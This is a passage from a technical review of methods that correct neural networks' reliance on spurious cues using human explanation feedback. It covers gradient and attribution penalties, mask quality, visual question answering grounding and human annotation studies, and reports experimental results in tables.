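Suppose that training requires a score of exactly 1 in the right direction, which stands in for the cross-entropy. This means $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$. Many pairs of weights satisfy the condition, and training chooses the pair that minimises

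$$\tfrac{1}{2}w_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\lambda)\,w_2^2 .$$

The weight penalty contributes $\tfrac12 w_1^2 + \tfrac12 w_2^2$. The explanation penalty adds $\tfrac12\lambda w_2^2$, because the input gradient for the cue is $w_2$. At the minimum, a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ gives $w_1 = \mu$ and $(1+\lambda)w_2 = 3\mu$. Putting these into the condition yields

$$w_1 = \frac{1+\lambda}{10+\lambda}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{3}{10+\lambda}.$$

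In the shifted test, the sign of the cue is random. When the cue disagrees with the label, the score in the direction of the label is $w_1 - 3w_2$, so the model is right only if $w_1 > 3w_2$. That requires $1+\lambda > 9$, or $\lambda > 8$.

| $\lambda$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Contribution of the cue, $3w_2$ | Accuracy with a random cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 50% |
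| 8 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 | Tie whenever the cue is wrong |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 100% |
| 98 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 100% |

Without the explanation penalty, the model relies more on the cue because the cue is larger. Each unit of weight on it adds three times as much to the score, so the same fit requires smaller weights. As $\lambda$ grows, the model still has to fit the labels, so $w_1$ rises even though no term directly rewards it. Training accuracy is 100% in every row, so validation data with the same cue cannot show which $\lambda$ is large enough.

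At $\lambda = 5$, the gradient of the true feature is already twice that of the cue. A heat map of gradients would look right, but the model still follows the cue whenever the two conflict.

The penalty fails in the same example if the data also contain a second cue of ±3 that nobody has masked. However large $\lambda$ becomes, the weights then approach 0.1 on the true feature and 0.3 on the second cue, and accuracy stays at 50% when that cue is random. The penalty helps only if the true feature is the easiest remaining one for the model to use.

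### Moving a network from one rule to another

Ross and colleagues tested whether the penalty has the same effect in a neural network, using images of 5 × 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule alone was enough to separate the classes, and the network learned the corner rule from every random starting point. When the researchers penalised gradients in the corners, the network learned the top-row rule instead. It learned a mixture of both rules over a wide range of weaker penalties and smaller numbers of masks.

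The top-row rule took more data to learn than the corner rule. With a penalty on every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty. With a penalty on the corners, accuracy was lower than without a penalty until the training set passed a certain size. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule may be inherently harder, since the four corners can all match in 4 ways but the three top-row pixels can all differ in 24 ways. Taking an easy cue away from a model can therefore increase the amount of data it needs.

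The best-known result comes from Decoy MNIST, a set of digit images with grey squares added. Penalising the model's input gradients inside the squares raised test accuracy from 55% to about the 96% reached on digits without squares. All these runs used the same weight penalty, so the explanation penalty explains the improvement.

An experiment on tabular data gave a similar result. Measurements of iris flowers were joined to breast-cancer records so that both predicted the label. Removing the flower measurements from the test set lowered the model's accuracy from 92% to 81%. When the model was penalised during training for explanations that relied on those measurements, its accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

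All of these experiments had favourable conditions. The masks were exact and covered the only planted cue, which never overlapped with the real evidence.

### Finding another explanation without a mask

Sometimes nobody knows which features to mark. For such cases, Ross and colleagues propose a procedure called "find-another-explanation", which builds the mask from the model's own gradients:

1. Train a model without an explanation penalty.
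2. Compute its input gradients on the training set, and mark every feature whose gradient is at least a set fraction of the largest one, often 67%.
3. Train a new model with a penalty on the marked features.
4. Add the features that the new model relies on to the mask and train again.
5. Stop when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change.

The result is a series of models that fit the data for different reasons. An expert then inspects them and chooses one. On the small colour images, the first model used the corner rule and the second used the top-row rule, while the third had noisy explanations and low accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, one round of penalties recovered the accuracy of a network trained without squares, although by the last round some explanations pointed to the squares again. On a collection of online discussions about atheism and Christianity, the words the models relied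 on changed from round to round, and test accuracy was unstable even though training accuracy mostly stayed high.

The procedure does not identify which explanation is right. It worked quickly on the digits because the first network relied on the squares. If that network had relied on the strokes, the next round would have penalised the strokes. Choosing among the networks therefore matters as much as finding them, and the expert has to choose by inspecting their explanations or testing them on data where the cue no longer predicts the label.

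### Penalising other kinds of explanation

Later methods keep the structure of the loss but replace the input gradient with a different explanation. Schramowski and colleagues penalise the Grad-CAM map inside the mask. In the notation of Friedrich and colleagues, the penalty is

$$\sum_n \big(M_n \cdot \operatorname{norm}(\text{Grad-CAM}(x_n))\big)^2,$$

where $M_n$ is the mask and norm rescales the map. This acts on larger patterns than single pixels and is also faster: in Friedrich and colleagues' tests on the digits, training took 291 seconds, compared with 492 for the input-gradient penalty and 96 without correction.

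Contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), which Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalises contribution instead of sensitivity. It splits the score into $\beta$, the part that comes from a chosen group of features, and $\gamma$, everything else. It carries the two parts separately through the layers, and at the end they add up to the ordinary score. For the corner square in the earlier model of 3s and 7s, $\beta = 3x_2$, so a black square incurs no penalty. The penalty is

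$$\sum_i\sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - t_{i,S}\big\rVert_1,$$

where $S$ is a group of features in example $i$ and $t_{i,S}$ is the importance that a person considers right, usually zero for a cue.

The network computes $\beta$ on the way from input to output, so training needs no derivative of a derivative. One can also freeze the early layers and train only the last few. Rieger and colleagues report that CDEP uses much less memory than gradient penalties, especially with frozen layers. On Friedrich and colleagues' hardware, however, CDEP needed the most memory of the six methods tested and took 451 seconds on the digits. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), which presents a competing method, adds that contextual decomposition needs separate rules for each type of layer and may not fit attention-based networks.

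CDEP's main advantage is that it can treat a group of pixels differently from the same pixels in isolation. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test. An uncorrected network scored 0.2%. A single pixel can reveal a digit's colour but not its shape, so they penalised the contributions of single pixels. The input-gradient penalty left accuracy at 0.2%, while CDEP raised it to 31.0%, which is well above the 10% expected from guessing but far from solving the task. The researchers acknowledge that converting the images to grey would solve it.

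They also tested CDEP on the ISIC collection of skin-lesion photographs, where about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones contain a coloured patch. An algorithm found the patches by their colour, so nobody had to draw masks. The table shows results on test images without patches. F1 combines the share of cancers that the model detects with the share of its cancer predictions that are correct.

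| Training | Area under the ROC curve | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| No correction, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 |

CDEP has the best result, but it is only 0.01 and 0.02 better than simply leaving out the patched images. The poor result for input gradients is less conclusive than it looks, because Rieger and colleagues had to use small batches for that method due to memory limits, and they could not search widely for good settings.

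Friedrich and colleagues also describe a variant based on influence functions. It multiplies each input gradient by a term that measures how strongly a change to that pixel of a training image would change the trained parameters. The penalty is therefore largest for masked pixels that affect both the output and the trained parameters. The variant's developers claim that it converges faster and gives better explanations than input gradients alone. In Friedrich and colleagues' tests, training with it took 10 to 13 times as long as ordinary training, and they had to cap the penalty to keep training stable.

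### Rewarding the right evidence

All of these penalties require someone to identify the wrong evidence. Human importance-aware network tuning (HINT) uses a mask of the right evidence instead. In Friedrich and colleagues' version, the mask $M_n$ is 1 on the object, and the loss includes the squared difference between $M_n$ and the Grad-CAM map. They call this a reward strategy, but their formula sets the target outside the object to zero, so it also discourages attribution to everything else.

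Researchers disagree about whether it is easier to provide masks that mark wrong evidence or right evidence. Friedrich and colleagues argue that wrong reasons are easier to state, partly because irrelevant regions usually cover far more of an image than relevant ones. *Machine Learning from Explanations* argues the opposite, because marking the right evidence once is easier than listing every mistake a model might make. Which is easier depends on when the annotation happens. Marking a watermark is simple once an audit has exposed it. Annotators who label data before any model exists can point to a bird's beak but can't predict which cues a network will find.

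*Machine Learning from Explanations* argues that adding an explanation term to the loss can make training worse, because the gradients of the prediction error and the explanation term may point in opposite directions and cancel each other's progress. The paper instead handles the two in separate steps. It divides a convolutional network into a feature extractor and a classifier, and inserts a linear mapping layer between them. The first step is an ordinary training update of the whole network using the labels. The second step blanks out everything in the image except the marked evidence, computes the features of what is left, and adjusts only the mapping layer so that the mapped features of the full image come closer to those of the evidence alone.

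The paper tests this on small sets of images with two classes. In one set, foxes have triangular heads, cats have round heads, and both have rectangular bodies. After training on 50 images, the networks had to classify triangles and circles without bodies, which is possible only if they have learned the intended rule. Average accuracy over 30 networks was 58.7% with labels alone, 61.6% with the input-gradient penalty and 77.2% with the two-step method. With 1,000 training images, the figures were 84.6%, 82.2% and 91.6%.

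The two-step method did worse than labels alone, 82.5% to 83.4%, when trained on 1,000 images of which only a tenth were foxes. The paper also reports trying nine combinations of learning rates for its own method on the drawn images but only one learning rate for the gradient penalty. The results are encouraging for small datasets with a simple, known rule, but they don't show that rewarding works better in general.

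Encouraging a model to use a feature can also make its predictions fairer. Rieger and colleagues studied predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. Among those who did not, the uncorrected network rated 47% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants as high-risk. Hiding race from the network only changed these figures to 44% and 23%. When they used CDEP to increase the importance of race and its interactions with other features, the figures fell to 39% and 20%, with no loss of accuracy. They explain that the other features are distributed differently in the two groups, and a network can account for this only if it has race as an input.

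### Six methods on the same data

Friedrich and colleagues compared five of these loss-based methods against counterexamples. They used Decoy MNIST, a version of it with clothing images instead of digits, and skin-lesion images from ISIC19. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the shifted tests for the first two datasets and on images without coloured patches for ISIC19.

| Training | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
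|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| No squares in the data | 98.8 | 89.1 | – |

The methods barely differ on the digit images. On the clothing images, only the input-gradient penalty, the influence-function penalty and counterexamples come close to the accuracy achieved without the squares. HINT has no effect there, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to its reward strategy. That explanation is doubtful, because HINT gained 21 points on the same data when its masks covered only half of the object. There is also reason to be cautious about CDEP's gains, because it improved almost as much on the digits when its masks marked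 neither the square nor the digit.

These figures show the methods at their best, because Friedrich and colleagues chose each penalty weight by its accuracy on the shifted test, which is impossible without such a test. The chosen weights for the digits ranged from 1 for Grad-CAM to 1,000,000 for CDEP, so a weight that suits one method is a poor guide to the right weight for another.

Friedrich and colleagues also tested the corrections on networks that had already learned to use the squares. After 50 rounds of ordinary training, they switched on each correction and continued training. The networks recovered with four of the methods, but not with CDEP or the influence-function penalty. With the input-gradient penalty, accuracy dropped sharply before it rose again.

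No method raised accuracy on the skin lesions. Another way to check whether the networks relied on the patches is to use a second test set, which has the same malignant images but benign images with patches. The uncorrected network scored 4.6 points higher on this set than on the one without patches. The difference grew to 6.1 points after the input-gradient penalty and 14.2 after the influence-function penalty, and shrank only slightly with the Grad-CAM penalty and CDEP. Some of the difference may have nothing to do with patches, because the two sets contain different benign images. Still, these figures show little sign that the networks stopped using the patches.

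The explanations changed much more. To compute the wrong-reason score, Friedrich and colleagues keep only the positive attributions, select the pixels whose attribution exceeds a threshold, and measure the percentage of the masked area that these pixels cover. The table gives this score for two of the methods.

| Data and training | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no correction | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
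| Digits, input-gradient penalty | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Digits, Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| Skin lesions, no correction | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| Skin lesions, input-gradient penalty | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
| Skin lesions, Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |

For both penalties, the score falls by the largest proportion when training and measurement use the same explainer. This is expected, because training directly reduces that explainer's attributions inside the mask. HINT is an exception, because its Grad-CAM score on the digits rose from 38.7 to 46.8 even though it trains on Grad-CAM maps.

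A score from an explainer that played no part in training is more informative, but it can also mislead. After the input-gradient penalty, the digit network was as accurate as one trained without squares, yet LIME still gave it a score of 32.1. A bright square in the LIME map is therefore poor evidence that the network still depends on the square. The ISIC19 explanations suggest the same problem with unmasked cues as the two-feature example. After the input-gradient penalty was applied to the patches, the explanations highlighted the dark corners of a photograph, a cue that Friedrich and colleagues had not known about.

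### Keeping gradients small near the training examples

The input-gradient penalty measures the slope of the network's output only at the training examples. In Decoy MNIST, the ten shades of the squares are 25 brightness levels apart, so the output could in principle be flat at each shade and change steeply between them. The penalty would then be zero, even though the network would still be predicting the digit from the shade.

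Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this by penalising the largest gradient anywhere near the example. With $m$ for the mask and $\xi$ for a change to the input, their penalty is

$$\lambda \max_{\lVert\xi\rVert<\epsilon}\big\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x + m\odot\xi)\big\rVert_2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists element by element, so only the marked region changes. If this maximum is at most $\delta$, then no change to the cue smaller than $\epsilon$ can move the output by more than $\delta\epsilon$. The ordinary penalty gives no such guarantee.

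Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a neural network, so Ghitu and colleagues offer three approximations. The random version samples several changes to the cue and keeps the worst. The adversarial version searches for a bad change by following the slope. Both can miss the worst case. The certified version passes a range of possible inputs through the network to calculate bounds on the gradient, which overestimate the maximum. As printed, the formulas for all three measure how much the gradient varies around the example instead of how large it is. Penalising this variation alone would not penalise the cue in a linear model, where the gradient is the same everywhere.

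The table compares the three versions with the strongest earlier method in the paper, which combines the input-gradient penalty with a limit on how much the output can change when the input inside the mask changes. Each figure is the average of the accuracies for different groups of images, such as benign lesions with and without patches.

| Data | Earlier method | Random | Adversarial | Certified |
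|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with squares | 93.1 | 93.3 | 93.5 | 97.0 |
| Skin lesions with added squares | 70.2 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 78.2 |
| ISIC skin lesions | 83.3 | 87.3 | 85.7 | 85.4 |
| Plant images | 76.5 | 67.2 | 79.6 | 82.7 |

Ghitu and colleagues claim 20% fewer errors than the best earlier methods. The best version of their method on each dataset achieves this, with 24% to 57% fewer errors, but the best version differs between datasets. The certified version makes only 12% fewer errors on ISIC, and the random version does worse on the plants than a network with no correction, which scores 70.8. Someone without a shifted test would have to choose a version without knowing which of these results to expect.

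The certified version is also sensitive to the design of the network. Its accuracy dropped quickly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers. They report no certified results for the larger networks in the study, but the adversarial version worked on one of these, the language model BERT. For this test, they put "spielberg" at the start of every positive film review in the training set and "jonah" at the start of every negative one, then inserted one of the two words at random in the test reviews. Accuracy was 50.0% without correction, 71.4% with the input-gradient penalty and 86.8% with the adversarial version.

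Their results on ISIC suggest that correction could have affected some groups even though Friedrich and colleagues' comparison showed no gain. Without correction, accuracy was 51.7% for the worst group and 82.0% on average across groups. The input-gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy to 63.0% but lowered the group average to 72.5%. The random version raised both, to 78.2% and 87.3%. Overall accuracy can hide such changes because every image counts equally and benign images greatly outnumber malignant ones, so it can stay the same on ISIC while accuracy improves greatly for some patients or falls for others.

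Ghitu and colleagues also found that the weight penalty can account for much of the apparent success of explanation penalties. On Decoy MNIST, the accuracy of the earlier methods and of the adversarial version depended on the strength of the weight penalty and did not vary with the share of images that had masks. A weight penalty smooths the whole network, which makes it less sensitive to all inputs, including the cue. Their uncorrected network had no weight penalty, so comparing it with the corrected networks may overstate the effect of the explanation penalties. Ross and colleagues' original result does not have this weakness, because they kept the weight penalty fixed. The certified version also avoids it, because Ghitu and colleagues trained it on the digits without a weight penalty, and it failed only when it had no masks.

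## How good must the human feedback be, and how much of it is needed?

Explanation penalties have mostly been tested with ideal feedback. On Decoy MNIST, a program that knew where the grey squares were drew a mask for each of the 60,000 training images. People are unlikely to mark that many images by hand, so in practice a penalty has to work with a small number of masks, drawn by people who are in a hurry and sometimes make mistakes.

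### A few dozen masks

Friedrich and colleagues repeated their comparison with fewer masks, keeping them for only a random subset of the images in each training run. All six methods did better with more masks, but the input-gradient penalty needed only a few dozen to overcome the squares. Counterexamples needed considerably more, probably because each mask adds only one altered image to a training set of 60,000 in which the square still predicts the digit, whereas a larger weight on a penalty can make up for having few masks.

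The linear model with a true feature and a cue three times its size shows how this works. With masks on every example, the model coped with a random cue once the penalty weight $\lambda$ was above 8. If only a share $q$ of the examples have masks, the average penalty shrinks by the factor $q$, so the condition becomes

$$q\lambda > 8.$$

With masks on 1% of the examples, a $\lambda$ above 800 has the same effect as a $\lambda$ above 8 with masks on all of them. A linear model has the same slope at every example, so one mask is as informative as a thousand. In a neural network the slope differs between examples, so the masks have to cover the forms the cue takes, such as the ten shades of the squares and the four image corners where they appear.

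The figure of a few dozen also depends on the square appearing in every image. If a cue is rare, a few dozen random images may not include it, so someone has to search for affected images to mark.

Ghitu and colleagues varied the share of digit images with masks while keeping the number of images fixed. With the input-gradient penalty, accuracy on the worst group fell quickly as masks became scarcer, but they also reduced the weight penalty in proportion to the masks, which may explain part of the decline. Their certified version, which had no weight penalty, kept its accuracy as long as some images had masks. When they removed images and masks together, the certified version lost less than 10% of its accuracy on both the digits and the skin lesions with added squares.

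Ghitu and colleagues claim that masks on 20% of the training examples are enough, which is still 12,000 masks for a dataset the size of MNIST.

### Boxes around objects

In ordinary photographs, the misleading evidence is often the whole background, so it is easier to mark the object. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) used bounding boxes, rectangles around each object that take much less work to draw than exact outlines. It used PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, two collections of everyday photographs that often show several kinds of object at once. A network trained on them may, for example, treat a person as evidence for a bicycle.

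Their measure of success is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box. With $M$ equal to 1 inside the box and 0 outside, and $A^+$ for the positive attributions, it is

$$\text{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{h,w} M_{hw}A^+_{hw}}{\sum_{h,w}A^+_{hw}}.$$

The name stands for "energy-based pointing game". If the attributions add up to 6 inside the box and 4 outside, the score is 0.6. Rao and colleagues also train with this score by adding its negative to the loss, and call the result the Energy loss. They compare it with several older losses, including the L1 loss, which averages the difference between the attribution map and the box over all pixels.

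The L1 loss is lowest when attribution is equally high over the whole box, including background such as the gaps between the spokes of a bicycle. The Energy loss depends only on how much attribution lies inside the box, so the network can concentrate it on the object.

Drawing boxes on 1% of the VOC training images (25 photographs) raised the EPG score by up to 23 percentage points, while the classification F1 score fell by 0.3 points. With boxes on 10% of the images, results were very similar to those with full annotation. Rao and colleagues then enlarged the boxes by 10%, 25% and 50% during training. Networks trained with the L1 loss got steadily worse, while those trained with the Energy loss hardly changed.

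These gains are in where the attribution falls, which the training directly optimizes. Classification on VOC and COCO also improved in some configurations, and one network gained 7.2 points of EPG and 1.4 points of F1. More often, accuracy fell as attribution improved. Rao and colleagues explain that the test photographs contain the same helpful backgrounds as the training ones, so a network that ignores them has a harder task.

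They therefore ran a shifted test on Waterbirds-100, a set of composite images. In the training images, waterbirds always appear on water and landbirds always on land. In the test images, each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on either. With boxes for a random 1% of the training images, accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the Energy loss and to 51.1% with the L1 loss. Overall accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.2% with the Energy loss and to 69.5% with the L1 loss.

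The improvement is real, but most of the problem remains, since guessing between two kinds of bird would give 50% accuracy. Rao and colleagues used 1% of the boxes in all these runs, so the test doesn't show whether more would have helped.

### Masks that are incomplete or wrong

Friedrich and colleagues also tested faulty masks. Incomplete masks covered half of the grey square or, for HINT, which rewards the right evidence, half of the object. Arbitrary masks marked a rectangle of 5 × 3 pixels in the middle of the top or bottom edge, which contained no part of the square or the digit. A sound method should improve accuracy with incomplete masks but not with arbitrary ones. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on the shifted test, compared with an uncorrected network.

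| Training | Digits, arbitrary | Digits, half | Digits, correct | Clothing, arbitrary | Clothing, half | Clothing, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | +3.3 | +19.6 | +19.9 | +1.4 | +24.2 | +31.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | −4.2 | +9.5 | +18.5 | +7.9 | +12.4 | +20.3 |
| Influence-function penalty | −22.1 | +17.2 | +20.2 | −37.3 | +16.0 | +29.3 |
| CDEP | +17.8 | +17.9 | +18.2 | +12.2 | +16.8 | +18.4 |
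| HINT | +4.1 | +17.7 | +17.7 | −3.2 | +21.0 | −0.1 |
| Counterexamples | +0.3 | +6.7 | +20.0 | −1.2 | +3.4 | +29.4 |

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that incomplete masks are nearly as good as correct ones. On the digits, this holds for the input-gradient penalty, but incomplete masks cut the gain from the Grad-CAM penalty by about half and the gain from counterexamples by two thirds. On the clothing images, they also cut the gain from the influence-function penalty by almost half.

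It is surprising that half a mask works, because the unmarked half of the square has the same shade and predicts the label just as well. This may be because the network's filters cover 5 × 5 pixels, more than the whole 4 × 4 square, and the network applies them everywhere in the image. A filter that detects the shade in the unmarked half will usually respond to the marked half too, so the penalty weakens its response to both. If so, half a mask might be less effective for a cue whose two parts look different.

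Counterexamples don't have this advantage. They replace only the marked half of the square with noise, so the other half still identifies the digit in the new images. The faulty masks therefore add examples that train the model on the same spurious cue.

Arbitrary masks had little consistent effect when used with the input-gradient penalty, HINT or counterexamples. With the influence-function penalty, they seriously hurt performance on average, but results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 39.6 points on the digits. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that training sometimes produced a model that was only guessing.

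CDEP gained almost as much accuracy on the digits from arbitrary masks (17.8 points) as from masks that correctly marked the cue (18.2 points), with standard deviations of less than 2 points. Friedrich and colleagues say that CDEP fails their sanity check, and they question the rationale of a method that works whatever the feedback. They also say that it improves accuracy with empty masks, which mark nothing. This is much less certain, because the gains of 3.5 points on the digits and 6.0 on the clothing are smaller than their standard deviations.

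Ghitu and colleagues also corrupted the masks in several ways while varying how many images had one, and concluded that the quality of annotations matters more than their quantity. But quality depends on the kind of error as well as its size, and a method that tolerates one kind may not tolerate another. An enlarged box hardly affects the Energy loss but harms the L1 loss, and half a mask is enough for the input-gradient penalty but not for counterexamples.

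### Does the content of the feedback matter?

Without the arbitrary masks, CDEP's result on the digits would have looked like a successful correction. An explanation penalty changes two things at once: it adds information about which evidence is right or wrong, and it constrains the network in a way that may help regardless of that information. Training with meaningless feedback keeps the constraint but removes the information. If $A$ is accuracy on the shifted test, the total gain splits into two parts:

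$$A_{\text{correct}} - A_{\text{none}} = (A_{\text{correct}} - A_{\text{meaningless}}) + (A_{\text{meaningless}} - A_{\text{none}}).$$

Only the difference between correct and meaningless feedback depends on what the person marked.

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran this control on visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers questions about pictures. Such models often exploit the wording of the question. If most training questions that begin with "What sport" have the answer "tennis", a model can do well on those questions without using the picture. The dataset VQA-CPv2 exposes this reliance on wording because the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets.

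Two methods, the original version of HINT and self-critical reasoning (SCR), had improved accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by 8 to 10 points by making models more sensitive to image regions that people consider relevant. HINT compares how people and the model rank the regions. SCR penalises the model if the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one. Shrestha and colleagues retrained both with three kinds of meaningless feedback: inverted human scores, so that irrelevant regions counted as important; fixed random scores; and random scores redrawn in every round of training.

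The original model scored 40.1%. HINT reached 48.2% with human feedback and 48.0% to 48.1% with meaningless feedback. SCR reached 49.1% with human feedback and 49.1% to 49.2% without it. The differences between versions of the same method were not statistically significant. The versions trained on human and meaningless feedback were also either both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions.

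Shrestha and colleagues argue that HINT and SCR both work by making the model rely less on which answers were common in training. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and to 75.9% with SCR. On VQAv2, where the same answers are common in training and validation, both lowered validation accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

To test this account, they replaced the feedback with a loss term that pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying it to only 1% of the training data raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 to 48.9%. This is strong evidence that the methods didn't need human feedback to achieve their gains on this test.

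Human feedback did have some effect on the models' sensitivities. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as improperly grounded if the region that influenced it most was not among the three most relevant regions. Models trained on human feedback gave fewer such answers than those trained on meaningless feedback, but 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's were still improperly grounded.

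Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, responded with a method that does depend on the content of the feedback. It adds four terms to the usual loss:

- The model should still give the correct answer when only the marked regions remain.
- It should be uncertain when only the unmarked regions remain.
- Its attributions for unmarked regions should be close to zero.
- Its attributions as a whole should agree with the human ones.

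They evaluated the method on a shifted test similar to VQA-CPv2. The table compares the earlier methods' results with this method's results on CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with exact masks. The figures are percentage accuracy on each shifted test. The meaningless feedback is arbitrary masks for the digits and random scores for the questions.

| Method and data | No feedback | Meaningless feedback | Correct feedback |
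|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty, digits | 78.9 | 82.2 | 98.8 |
| CDEP, digits | 78.9 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| HINT, VQA-CPv2 | 40.1 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| SCR, VQA-CPv2 | 40.1 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| VisFIS, CLEVR-XAI | 36.8 | 33.3 | 43.8 |

The content of the feedback accounts for most of the gain from the input-gradient penalty and almost none of the gain from CDEP, HINT or SCR. VisFIS does worse with random feedback than with none, presumably because it then learns to answer from regions that don't contain the answer. The 10.5-point gap between random and correct feedback therefore overstates how much the feedback helps. Ying and colleagues use a stricter comparison, a model trained with random regions hidden and without feedback. It scored 39.1%, 4.7 points lower than VisFIS with correct feedback.

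The program that generated the scenes in CLEVR-XAI also produced exact masks of the relevant regions. In VQA-HAT, the marks come from people, who used a mouse to uncover the parts of blurred photographs they needed to answer the questions. On VQA-HAT's shifted test, VisFIS scored 31.2%, compared with 29.3% for the model trained with randomly hidden regions and 27.5% for VisFIS with random feedback. This advantage is smaller than on CLEVR-XAI, but noisy human marks may not be the cause, because the pictures and questions also differ.

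Faulty input can also make good feedback useless. Many VQA models receive a set of features for each image region detected by a separate program, rather than the pixels themselves. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that these features often don't match what the picture contains. If a person correctly marks a dog but its features resemble those of a cat, a model that relies on the marked region has the wrong evidence. They find that visual grounding methods can be much more effective once the evaluation corrects for this mismatch. The failures on VQA-CPv2 may therefore be due partly to the input rather than to the idea of using human marks.

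### What people do when they correct explanations

Friedrich and colleagues simulated all their feedback, including the errors. Real people may make different errors, and these may depend on what they have just seen. In explanatory interactive learning, the algorithm chooses which examples to show and in what order, and a run of good or bad explanations could affect how carefully a person checks the next one.

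*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reviews two earlier studies with partly conflicting results. Nourani and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw a system's mistakes early underestimated it, while those who saw correct decisions first relied on it too much and did worse on their own task. Their participants chose which items to inspect but couldn't correct the system. In the study by Honeycutt and colleagues (2020), participants could correct the model. Making corrections reduced their trust in the model and how accurate they thought it was, but the order of good and bad sessions had no significant effect.

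Pesenti and colleagues designed two larger experiments to resemble a real correction task. Participants saw blurred photographs, each containing one face and a blue box that supposedly showed which part of the image an AI classifier had used. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face, and could not resize it. There was no classifier, and the researchers had placed the boxes themselves, exactly on the face, overlapping it by a quarter, or entirely off it.

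In the first experiment, 359 people each checked the same 40 images, with correct boxes on 60% of them. For one group the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, for another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for the third it stayed at 60%. The second experiment had 354 participants and two sessions of 40 images. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. Participants then heard that the model had been updated with everyone's feedback, and all groups received the same second session, with 60% correct boxes.

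The order in which people saw the model's errors made little difference. Pesenti and colleagues measured the accuracy of the feedback as the share of the face that the participant's final box covered. It averaged 75% or 76% in every group in the first experiment, and 78% in all three groups in the second session of the second experiment. The clearest effect was on images where the face was hard to find and the model's box was wrong. In the first experiment, the final boxes of people who had seen many errors early overlapped the model's wrong boxes by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups. This suggests that early errors made people slightly less willing to follow the model. In the second experiment, the order had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the model, perhaps because they reset their expectations after the supposed update. Ratings of the model's accuracy and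 trustworthiness did not differ between groups in either experiment.

Pesenti and colleagues describe the overall quality of the feedback as high, but participants in the first experiment also made correct boxes worse. They raised the wrong boxes' average coverage of the face from 12.5% to 69%, but lowered the correct boxes' coverage from 100% to 80%. Over all 40 images, coverage therefore rose only from about 65% to 76%. On the difficult images, people moved so many correct boxes that the coverage of those boxes fell from 100% to 67%. A person who replaces every explanation with their own marking can thus undo part of the benefit, especially when the model is already right most of the time.

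The blur and the time limit made the task artificially hard, and people with more time would presumably do better. But finding a face needs no expertise, and participants knew what the right evidence was. A doctor looking at a heat map of an X-ray, by contrast, may have to decide whether a highlighted area matters.

People also made different errors from those that Rao and colleagues simulated. An enlarged box still contains the whole object, so the Energy loss never discourages the network from using any part of it. If a box covers only two thirds of a face, the same loss would discourage the network from using the other third, which is real evidence. The robustness of the Energy loss to enlarged boxes is therefore little evidence that it is robust to misplaced ones.

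## How are explanations used to rewrite or extend the training data?

An explanation penalty needs a differentiable explainer and control over the loss. Changing the training data needs neither, but its success depends on the quality of the edited examples, because an edit can leave traces of the spurious cue, add a new cue or damage the real evidence.

### Copies with the marked region changed

CAIPI adds counterexamples to the training data when a prediction is right but its explanation is wrong. For each component that a person marks as irrelevant, the system makes *c* copies of the example, changes only that component and keeps the label. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) gives three options for the new value: a random one, a chosen alternative, or the value from another training example of the same class. If the person marks two components and *c* is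 3, one correction produces six counterexamples.

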